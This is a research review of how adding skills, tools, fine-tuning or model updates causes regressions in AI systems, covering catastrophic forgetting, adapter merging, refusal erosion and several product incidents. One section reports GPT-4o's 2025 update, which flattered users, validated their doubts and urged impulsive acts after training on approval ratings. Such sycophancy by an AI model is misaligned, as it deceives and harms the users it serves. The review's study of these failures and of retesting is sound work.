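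Selection accuracy fell more steeply with much larger libraries in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026). *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, gives the paper's results as 96% to 98% accuracy with 16 to 32 skills, 92% with 64, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. In another test from the same paper, which held the library at 20 skills, accuracy was 100% when the skills were all different and fell by 18% to 30% when the library consisted of pairs of similar ones. Accuracy therefore depends on how similar the skills are as well as how many there are, so developers adding a skill should at least retest tasks that use similar existing skills.

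An agent that chooses the wrong skill can still complete its task, and studies of whole-task success have mixed results. *ComplexMCP* (2026) found that success declined for several of four models as irrelevant tools were added. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites earlier studies that also found a decline, including one that increased the number of tools from 1 to 11,100. But *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) found no clear change for five models on 350 tasks, even when every unneeded tool had the same name as a needed one. The required tools were always available in that experiment, so it did not test whether an agent could find them in a large catalogue.

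How the agent sees the tools may explain some of the difference. *GatewayBench* (2026) increased the number of irrelevant tools available to GPT-5.1 from 158 to 358. Success hardly changed (44.7% and 43.7%) with software that reveals tools only when the agent searches for them. It was also fairly steady with two other systems. In a larger experiment, however, success eventually fell when the software listed every tool in the prompt.

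Removing tools is another way to measure whether they do harm. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) gave two models software faults to diagnose, with access to system logs, a chat service and a project tracker. Removing the chat service and tracker did not significantly change accuracy, but removing the logs as well reduced it. Each model had only 25 runs per condition. With a success rate near 50%, that many runs can reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more, so the study could have missed a moderate harm or benefit from the chat service and tracker.

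Li and colleagues found that skills helped less on tasks that came with more of them. The benefit was 18 to 19 points on tasks with up to three skills and 10.1 points on tasks with four or more. However, the two groups contained different tasks, and those with more skills may have been harder.

*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) proposes measuring a new skill's benefit twice, once alone and once alongside other skills. The difference shows how much the other skills affect the new one. To find regressions, testers would also have to run the tasks that depend on the older skills.

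Lee and colleagues plan to vary an agent's library from 1 to 140 skills and count how often the agent calls the right one. They will also test whether a skill's description affects the agent when the skill isn't called. For this, they will install a skill for running a project's tests or updating its documentation, then give the agent a programming task that asks for neither. If the agent does the extra work more often than it would without the skill, just having the skill available has changed its behaviour. They plan 20 runs with a skill and 20 without for each combination of model and harness, so they would usually miss an increase from 50% to 70%.

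## Experiments that train a new ability into an existing network

Training a new ability into a language model changes weights that its old abilities also use, whereas installing a skill or a tool leaves the weights unchanged. A network can lose old abilities when it learns a new task, which researchers now call catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989, in work on networks that learn one task after another.

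### How new training overwrites an old ability

A model with two weights, a and b, can show the problem. The model receives two numbers and outputs a times the first plus b times the second. Both weights start at 1. The old task is to output 2 for the input (1, 1), which the model already does. The new task is to output 3 for the input (1, 0).

Training changes a weight only if the weight affects the error. In the new task, the second number is 0, so b doesn't affect the error and stays at 1, while training raises a to 3. The model now outputs 3 + 1 = 4 on the old task.

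The model could have learned both tasks, since a = 3 and b = −1 gets both right. Training finds this solution if developers mix old examples in with the new ones. Limiting how far the weights move does not help, because preserving the old task means changing both weights instead of only a. If developers penalise changes in a as heavily as errors on the new task, a stops at 2 and the model gets both tasks wrong.

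Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, found the same pattern in a small image-recognition network. The network recognised items of clothing with 88.7% accuracy, but this fell to 16.7% when they trained it to tell odd digits from even ones. They tried twelve ways of changing how the weights moved during training, and none kept accuracy on clothing above 54.2%. Penalising changes in the network's outputs kept accuracy on clothing above 86%.

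### Adding images and sound

To let a language model work with images, developers usually attach an encoder, which converts a picture into numbers, and a projector, which converts those numbers into a form the model can take as input. They often train the language model's own weights at the same time. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Extending Modality The Right Path Towards Omni-Modality?*, gave text-only tests to several models extended this way and to the language models they were built from. The table shows the results for Qwen2-7B and three extended versions.

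| Text-only test | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA-Video | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 35.1% | 40.0% | 37.7% | 37.9% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 58.2% | 48.6% | 48.8% | 28.6% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.0% | 49.8% | 47.2% | 14.6% |
| Programming, one attempt (HumanEval+) | 54.2% | 37.6% | 41.8% | 0.0% |
| Harmful requests that succeeded (HarmBench) | 15.9% | 11.4% | 36.0% | 34.1% |

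All three extended models scored higher on knowledge and lower on instructions, mathematics and programming. LLaVA-OneVision scored exactly zero on programming, which suggests that it stopped writing answers in the form the test requires, so it may still be able to program.

The results only partly support Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that larger models suffer less because they have spare weights. In mathematics, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 lost 5.3 points and the 7-billion version lost 10.2. But the larger model lost more than the smaller one in instruction following (18.5 points against 9.6) and single-attempt programming (24.8 against 16.6). In the audio model they tested, the rate of successful harmful requests fell from 8.2% to zero, which contradicts their statement that safety worsened in every extended model except Qwen2-VL-7B.

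These studies compare finished products, so other differences in training could explain part of the losses. Further training on images can also be harmless. *Staying VIGILant* (2026) describes extra training that made a multimodal model rely more on the picture. The model's scores on text-only tests of knowledge and arithmetic changed by less than 0.2 points, within the variation between random seeds. But the model could already handle images, and the two benchmarks cover only a small part of what it can do.

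### Training on a narrow task

Developers mostly use two kinds of training to improve a model at a particular task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the two by training each model on one task, then measuring the average change in accuracy on tests of other abilities, including mathematics and safety. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement.

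| Trained on | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the training text. Reinforcement learning trains on answers that the current model already produces some of the time, so the model needs to change less. Supervised fine-tuning also caused little forgetting when the researchers had the model write new example answers before each pass through the data.

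The losses in this table are averages, which can hide severe damage. Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text, on one task at a time and tested it on ten other benchmarks. One run reached 99.8% accuracy on questions about medical images, but its score for counting objects in pictures fell by 67%. Other benchmarks improved in such runs, so the averages stayed flat. A 67% fall is far too large to be noise, even though the worst of ten noisy results will usually look bad when nothing has changed. Kumar and colleagues found much less forgetting in text-only models, which may be why Chen and colleagues saw so little of it.

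Even for text, the choice of tests matters. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models on legal or medical material and measured how their scores changed on 28 benchmarks. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model improved by 0.4% on a knowledge benchmark and 0.7% on instruction following, but its multilingual performance fell by 16.4%. Gemma models complied with underspecified requests 54.9% less often. Some of these changes may be improvements for certain users, such as a lawyer who might prefer a model that declines a request with missing information.

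Supervised fine-tuning caused an average decline of 12.7%. Under matched conditions, the average decline was 2.7% for preference training, which shows the model pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. Replacing the legal data with general data did not consistently reduce the declines.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) used paired comparisons on almost 30 combinations of model and training. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with larger losses in knowledge and culture, and mathematics and logic often improved substantially.

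They also subtracted the losses expected from lucky guesses, but their formula subtracts too little. Suppose a model answers 80% of four-choice questions correctly and all its errors come from random guesses. To get 20% wrong, it must guess on 26.7% of the questions, and it gets a quarter of those right (6.7% of the total). If it guessed again without having forgotten anything, three quarters of those lucky answers would become wrong, which is 5% of all questions. The formula subtracts only 1.3%, because it multiplies the 6.7% by the model's overall error rate of 20% instead of the 75% chance that a guess is wrong. The true amount of forgetting is therefore probably even lower than they report.

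Comparing a finished model with its best earlier version can also introduce bias. The best of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck, so the model can seem to have forgotten something when it has not. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reduces this bias by splitting 160 answers per question into two halves, using one to identify the best version and the other to measure how good it was.

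### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

New training can also weaken a model's existing ability to refuse harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data and tested the 138 resulting versions on 288 harmful requests. In 84 of the versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

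The change in compliance depended heavily on the type of training data. Adapters trained on three general collections of instructions and answers typically raised compliance by 15 to 22 points. Training on arithmetic problems or medical exam questions usually changed it by only a few points, but arithmetic training raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. Repeating the training with a different random seed changed the result by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Testers therefore can't assume that a newly trained version refuses as reliably as an earlier one made from the same data.

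The evidence on arithmetic training conflicts. Cao and colleagues found almost no change in the safety of Llama-3.1-8B, while *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in the same model after training on the same problems. Different training settings or safety tests could explain the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, retesting refusals after any fine-tuning seems sensible, especially as the tests take little compute compared with the training.

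### Combining separately trained adapters

The most common kind of adapter, LoRA, leaves a network's original weights frozen and adds a small correction to them. Developers can train one adapter for programming and another for medicine, then add both corrections to the same network in the hope of getting both abilities without further training.

Suppose two teams separately train adapters for the two-weight model, on tasks that both need a = 3. Since a starts at 1, each adapter adds 2, and together they raise a to 5, which is wrong for both tasks. Averaging the changes would work here, but only because both tasks need the same change. If one task needed a to stay at 1, the average would suit neither.

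In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), researchers merged four adapters into Llama-3.1-8B. The simplest method reduced accuracy from 70.7% to 60.3% on arithmetic problems and from 62.8% to 44.5% on programming problems. Accuracy barely changed on a harder mathematics test, where the original model had scored only 15.4%. Two better methods kept arithmetic accuracy close to the original: adding the corrections at reduced strength, and TIES, which drops small corrections and settles conflicts between positive and negative ones. When the set included a defective adapter, the arithmetic loss from simple merging rose from 10.5 to 21.7 points, so it is worth checking each adapter before merging.

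Even with a better merging method, the performance lost in merging can depend on how the adapters were trained. In *HiP-LoRA* (2026), ordinary adapters lost an average of 13.8 points after merging with TIES, while adapters trained with limits on how much they could alter the network's most important directions lost 4.7.

Merging adapters can also produce behaviour that testing each one separately may miss. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) finds that merging can bring back latent traces of reasoning, and attributes this to conflicts in the network's final layers. This would be an emergent property by Porter and colleagues' definition if no single adapter caused it.

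Developers can reduce interference by keeping the adapters separate. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) describes a system that chooses and weights adapters for each input, giving irrelevant ones almost no influence. Interference was not a major problem in that system. *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) proposes keeping the trained adapters frozen and learning only a small set of connections between them.

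### Whether the old ability is gone

A failed test doesn't show that training has erased an ability. Cao and colleagues investigated this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. They trained the probes on each original model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned versions.

At the end of the user's request, the probes still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the model began its answer, however, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. The information was still present, but it seems to have had less influence on the answer. A probe cannot confirm this explanation because it can't show whether the network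 uses the information it contains.

A model can also fail tests of other abilities that it still has. Harmon and colleagues found that models specialised for programming sometimes answered ordinary questions and then continued with code, which made the answers hard to extract. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt reduced the problem. In Thede and colleagues' experiments, Llama models lost 13.5% of their instruction-following score after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced the loss to 1.7%. The models may have kept the ability throughout, or they may have learned it again.

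A more direct way to measure fragility is to disable part of a network and see what fails. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with attention heads, the units that carry information between positions in the text. They identified the heads that Qwen2.5-3B used to answer chemistry questions, then repeated the search after supervised fine-tuning and after further reinforcement learning.

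The original model used 297 heads, just over half of the total. The fine-tuned model still used 52% of those 297, and the model trained with reinforcement learning used 68%. The 52% is close to chance, because the fine-tuned model used 46% of all heads and a random selection of that size would include about 46% of the original 297. Either fine-tuning changed almost everything about how the model answers these questions, or the search doesn't find the same heads reliably. Running the search twice on the unchanged model would help distinguish these explanations.

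They also disrupted individual heads and measured how much less likely the correct answer became. Training was no more likely to change the heads that mattered most than the ones that mattered little. But the heads came from a search on chemistry questions, so the experiment doesn't show which other abilities depend on them. Finding out would require disrupting small groups of heads or weights and testing many functions each time, ideally before and after training a new ability.

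Comparing the fragility of different abilities also requires a common scale. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) measures how much of an adapter's improvement over the model without it remains after merging. If an adapter raises accuracy on a yes-or-no task from 50% to 90%, and merging reduces it to 80%, the merged model has kept 30 of the 40 points, or 75%. Dividing 80 by 90 would give 89% and make the ability look more robust than it is. The paper uses this scale to compare abilities that an adapter was trained for with "emergent" abilities, which the adapter gained without being trained for them.

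### Whether a change in outputs predicts forgetting

Developers rarely have tests for everything a model can do, so they would benefit from a way to predict forgetting from the new task alone. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities for different answers have changed:

KL = Σ p_old × ln(p_old / p_new), summed over the possible answers.

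If the old model gives two answers probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the new one gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.04. If the new model gives them 50% each, it is about 0.37.

Shenfeld and colleagues first tested this on a small network that classified clothing and digits. Divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In language models, divergence explained 71%. For the small network, they also constructed labels that taught the new task perfectly with the least possible divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than a correlation because they changed the divergence deliberately.

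*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) partly supports them. As training on arithmetic problems increased a model's divergence, its safety and helpfulness scores fell. However, the scores of larger models fell less at the same divergence.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship between divergence and forgetting. Reinforcement learning produced less of both than supervised training, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. But the correlation across all their models, methods and tasks was 0.52, so a straight line explains only about 27% of the variation. Higher divergence could also come with less forgetting. When they trained a small Llama model on general knowledge with two sets of example answers, the version with a divergence of 39.3 lost 34.6 points on other tasks, while the version with a divergence of 48.4 lost 28.9.

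Two further studies add to the doubt, although neither is strong evidence. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six results in each comparison. Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that their reinforcement-learning model forgot less despite a larger divergence. However, they measured divergence on tests of old abilities, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' claim is about divergence on the new task.

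The two-weight model shows why divergence on the new task can't always determine forgetting. The solutions a = 3, b = 1 and a = 3, b = −1 give the same output on the new task, so their divergence there is identical, but one ruins the old task and the other preserves it. In practice, Kumar and colleagues penalised divergence on the new task's own prompts in some runs, and one of these still lost 36% on its worst benchmark.

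Divergence may still be a useful warning, since training methods could tend to find similar solutions in practice. A large value is a good reason to test more, but a small one doesn't justify skipping tests of functions that matter.

### Training that limits regressions

Developers can also try to prevent regressions during training. Positive-congruent training, introduced for image classifiers in 2021, trains a new model to partly imitate the old one, with extra weight on examples the old model got right. In 2024, MUSCLE applied imitation to language model updates, using an additional adapter. Both methods are designed to reduce negative flips and need examples of the tasks they are meant to protect.

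Kumar and colleagues' method, content-free anchoring, needs no such examples. It works as follows:

1. Generate sequences of random tokens (1,280 sequences in the main experiments).
2. Run the original model on them once and store a summary of its predictions for each next token.
3. During training on the new task, penalise the model when its predictions on these sequences differ from the stored ones.

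The experiments covered three tasks and three sizes of Qwen3-VL. With the new method, the largest fall on any of the ten benchmarks was between 0.1% and 9.1%, depending on the task and model size. Every existing method run on all nine combinations lost at least 36% on some benchmark. On six previously unused benchmarks, the largest fall in one of the trained models was 7.4%. Most results come from a single training run, but the differences are large and also appeared in two other families of models.

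Random text can protect useful abilities. A plausible explanation is that it passes through many of the weights those abilities use, so keeping the outputs stable limits changes that the new task doesn't require. Kumar and colleagues also prove that protecting an ability that conflicts with the new task requires relevant examples, as in the two-weight model, where both tasks depend on a.

Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, studies models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Zhang's method, ReFrain, is meant to make such a model choose "none of the above" when a question has no valid answer. It leaves the model frozen and adds a classifier that scores how answerable each question looks. ReFrain replaces the model's answer with "none of the above" only if the score is below a threshold.

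Zhang sets the threshold using 2,406 answerable questions. In the strictest version, the threshold is as high as possible without rejecting any answer the model got right. The table compares this version, a more lenient one and two methods that train the model further. The tests contained 5,626 answerable questions and 5,052 unanswerable ones.

| Method | Correct abstentions | Correct answers lost | Errors corrected |
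|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.63% | – | – |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed when setting the threshold | 61.94% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, losses of up to 0.5% allowed | 74.05% | 8 | 0 |
| Training an adapter with an added image–text signal | 64.65% | 62 | 41 |
| Ordinary training to abstain | 87.47% | 140 | 33 |

On answerable questions, the adapter lost 62 correct answers and gained 41, so accuracy fell by only 0.37 points. It also lost 17 of the 57 correct answers that the model had learned in its previous round of training, while the strict version of ReFrain kept all 57.

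The only regression ReFrain can cause is rejecting a correct answer, so one threshold controls the risk. At the classifier's usual threshold, it lost 298 correct answers. When Zhang applied the strict version to two other models, it lost two correct answers on one and four on the other, so the "regression-free" in ReFrain's full name applies only to the questions used to set the threshold. ReFrain is also much less effective at abstaining than ordinary training, and it cannot correct the model's other mistakes.

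### What frozen weights protect

If developers freeze the language model and train only an image encoder and projector, a text-only request goes through the same calculations as before. Old text-only tests can then fail only for other reasons, such as a new prompt or ordinary variation between runs. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that training the language model too is important for keeping abilities such as learning from examples in the prompt, so developers may have to choose between a guarantee that text processing stays the same and better performance with images.

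An adapter on a frozen network gives a weaker guarantee, because it can change any answer while it is active. Of Cao and colleagues' 138 versions, 120 used adapters with the original weights frozen, and in 66 of those, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Adapters did less damage than training all the weights. Among the Llama-3.1-8B versions with weakened refusals, those with adapters complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests, while those with all weights trained complied with 54% to 84%. Thede and colleagues found that smaller adapters caused less forgetting but also learned less of the new task.

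Adapters can still be an important part of the protection against forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that robot-control models learned a series of tasks with little forgetting when researchers combined a large pretrained model, reinforcement learning and LoRA. Removing any of the three led to catastrophic forgetting.

Developers can keep more of the network's existing functions unchanged by switching an adapter on only for the requests that need it, because the frozen network handles every other request as it did before. They can skip old tests that never activate the adapter if a fixed rule controls the switch. If a learned classifier controls it, they first have to check which old tests now activate the adapter.

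## Regressions observed in deployed products and across model releases

In the experiments described so far, researchers changed a system to see what would break. Companies test product updates before release to avoid regressions, but some have still reached users. In a few cases, the company has published an account of which tests it ran and what they missed.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the old version the next day.

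OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the company ran before a release:

- Stored test questions covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.
- In A/B tests, a small number of users received the new version. They seemed to like it.
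- Experienced staff tried the model themselves. Some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company gave good scores more weight than a few testers' unease and went ahead with the release.

The testers' warning may have been more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users with over-the-top language.

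The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this problem. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and the A/B tests also measured those ratings, along with users' preferences and how much they used the product. A model trained to win users' approval should do well on such tests whether or not its answers have improved.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, its "early assessment" was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. They included better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

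Two new rewards could together cause a regression that neither causes alone. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main reward gives an honest answer 0.20 points more than a flattering one, and two new rewards each give the flattering answer 0.12 points more. With either new reward alone, the honest answer still scores 0.08 higher. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.04 higher, and developers who had tested each reward separately would have seen nothing wrong.

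A simpler explanation that also fits is that each change made the model slightly more sycophantic, by too little for anyone to notice, and the effects added up without any interaction. Testing each subset of the changes could distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI's account reports no such tests.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an extra phase in which volunteers would try some new versions early.

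### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes:

| Change | In effect | Result of testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results, much less delay |
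| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Passed, despite a bug |
| Prompt line limiting the length of text | 16 to 20 April | No regressions in several weeks |

In the first change, Anthropic made medium effort the default because the model sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program appeared frozen. Tests had correctly found a small loss of quality, which Anthropic knowingly accepted. It had misjudged what users wanted, and more regression tests would not have corrected that mistake.

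The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it has a record of why it made each edit. To make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break, engineers meant to delete the old reasoning once, but the bug deleted it again on every later turn. The agent kept working with almost no record of its reasons, and users noticed repetition, forgetfulness and odd tool choices.

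This change got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug involved the part of Claude Code that manages the conversation, the interface to the model, and the model's extended reasoning. It appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour, so a test that started a new session and ran straight through would have missed it.

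Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One affected how messages queued on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic later had Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 review the faulty code along with related code. Only Opus 4.7 found the bug, and one known bug is too little evidence to estimate how many unknown bugs such a review would catch.

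The third change added a prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. After complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

The drop is weaker evidence than it seems because Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks or evaluations it used. By the earlier formula, detecting a net loss of 3 points takes about 870 paired tasks if 10% of results change, and the worst result from many evaluations will often look bad by chance. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic was still right not to wait for stronger evidence, since removing one line had little downside.

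Anthropic says the new line caused the harm "in combination with other prompt changes". Its account doesn't include the effect of the line alone, so the changes may have interacted, but this isn't established.

The timing of the changes made the causes of the problems harder to find. The first two changes overlapped for almost two weeks. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, but people who resumed old sessions still had the bug for another three days, and the new prompt line arrived six days after the bug was gone. Each change also affected different users, so no single date or group matched all the complaints. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its evaluations didn't reproduce the problems.

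Anthropic promised several changes to its testing:

- More of its staff will use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations on each model, and engineers will continue to measure the effect of individual lines.
- Instructions written for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that might trade away quality will get broader tests, a waiting period and a gradual release.
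- The automated code reviewer will have access to more of the related code.

### An old workaround that hid a second bug

The clearest case of interaction comes from an earlier set of faults, in August and September 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that Anthropic's software had sometimes dropped the most likely next token when generating text. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround.

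Removing the workaround exposed a second bug that it had been masking. This bug was in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, and it appeared only with certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. Engineers reproduced it separately, so the evidence for an interaction is much stronger here than for GPT-4o.

Another fault from the same weeks also became serious only after a second change. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for longer texts. On 29 August, Anthropic changed how it distributed its traffic, which misrouted more requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Engineers didn't immediately connect this change with the rise in complaints because it was routine.

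Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which is a real example of redundancy hiding a failure.

### False braking in Tesla cars

Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a software update to drivers who were testing its "Full Self-Driving" beta. By the next morning, some were reporting false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking, which can cause the car behind to crash into them. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which the company filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes how the fault developed:

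1. The car was in a standby mode in which one of its two computer chips sleeps.
2. As the car woke up, the updated software failed to keep the two chips communicating properly.
3. The neural networks that process video on the affected chip then ran less consistently than they should.
4. When other vehicles were nearby, the system could calculate negative velocities for them.
5. The car warned the driver or braked.

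To fix the fault, Tesla corrected the communication between the chips. The cause was therefore in ordinary code, although the fault affected a safety function through neural networks. A test drive that began with both chips awake would have missed it. Kuhn and colleagues' argument for testing small combinations of settings does not cover faults that depend on a sequence of events, as this one did.

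Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On cars that had, the company disabled the warnings and automatic braking or restored older software. Engineers could reproduce the fault reliably by that evening. They tested a correction overnight and released it on 25 October. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

The recall covered 11,728 cars, slightly more than the 11,704 in Tesla's first filing. The company received 39 reports that were or might have been about the fault, roughly one for every 300 cars. If each test car had the same chance of revealing the fault, a trial with 100 cars would have a 72% chance of missing it. Professional testers would probably report false braking more reliably than customers do, but a short trial could still easily miss the fault.

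### Why incidents can't give a rate

These incidents show that regressions can get past large companies' tests. They don't show how often this happens, because companies usually publish such accounts after many people have complained. Updates that break nothing, or only something few people use, seldom lead to a public report.

Complaints aren't a reliable count of regressions either. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation into complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that found no single large cause. The Codex team tested successive versions of the program, the effect of web search, and two months of prompt changes, and found no regression from any. The account doesn't give the size of the tests, so they may have missed small regressions.

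The team found some smaller problems. A bug that could make the agent switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, and some older hardware gave slightly worse results. Performance also fell as a session used more compactions, in which the model summarises a conversation that has almost filled the context window, then continues from the summary. A growing share of sessions used compaction.

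It is unclear whether compaction caused a regression. Without it, users would have had to start a new session, so a fair test would compare continuing from a summary with starting again. Users had also connected more tools to Codex over time, so some complaints could have come from people giving the same system harder work.

### Judging search results with successive models

Researchers can avoid relying on complaints by giving successive releases the same task. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had language models grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3. They compared these grades with human grades on two collections from 2019 and 2020. They swapped models within six families (Gemini Flash, Gemini Flash Lite, GPT Mini, GPT Nano, Qwen and Llama) and kept the prompts fixed.

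With one prompt, UMBRELA, the model grades the passage directly. With the other, EXAM, the model rates how well the passage answers a list of questions, and the software derives a grade from the ratings. Yu and colleagues counted a regression whenever the old model's grade matched the human grade exactly and the new model's did not.

The paper describes its regression rates as shares of the old model's correct grades, but this can't be right. With UMBRELA, GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade for 55.8% of passages in one collection and 60.3% in the other. The paper gives a regression rate of 28% for the update to GPT-5 Mini. Losing 28% of those matches would lower the match rate by at most 17 percentage points, but it fell by at least 20 in both collections. The rates do make sense as shares of *all* grades. The table converts them into shares of the old model's correct grades, shown as ranges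 because the published rates combine the two collections.

| Update, using UMBRELA | Regressions as a share of all grades | Share of correct grades lost | Change in exact matches, 2019 and 2020 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 28.0% | 46–50% | −20.2, −21.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 22.6% | 38–39% | −15.4, −10.7 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 6.7% | 28–29% | +13.0, +16.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | 5.7% | 10–12% | +7.3, +3.1 |
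| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | 2.3% | 4–5% | +1.6, −0.4 |

Llama 3.1 matched the human grade far more often than Llama 3 did, but it misgraded more than a quarter of the items that Llama 3 had graded correctly. The regressions are therefore worse than the paper's description suggests.

Some of the smaller losses may be noise. Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash models three times on one collection, and the overall share of exact matches varied by less than 0.1 points. They conclude from this that the differences between versions are real. But individual grades can change from run to run while the total stays steady, as the repeated runs in *AgentLens* showed. Counting the grades that changed between the three repeats would show how much of the 2.3% is due to chance.

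GPT-5 Mini matched fewer human grades than GPT-4o Mini with the UMBRELA prompt, but more with the EXAM prompt. A developer who had tested the new model with only one prompt would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. As with replacing a robot controller, the result of replacing a model depends on the rest of the system.

The new model may still have recognised relevance about as well as the old one. On the 2020 collection, its grades correlated with the human grades at 0.544, compared with 0.550 for the old model, even though exact matches fell by more than 21 points. This could happen if the new model was consistently stricter or more generous. If so, adjusting the prompt or converting the grades might recover much of the loss.

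For the Gemini Flash family, Yu and colleagues asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to explain the regressions. With EXAM, it attributed a third of them to overly strict grading of marginally relevant passages. In another 18%, the newer model's written reasoning was sound but contradicted its final grade. These explanations are tentative because Gemini 3.8 Flash was partly judging its own mistakes, and the researchers checked only 50 of almost 12,000 cases.

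Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates of small models with public weights, looking for a way to predict which correct answers would become wrong after an update. In one example, the old Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but the new one answered "howler monkey".

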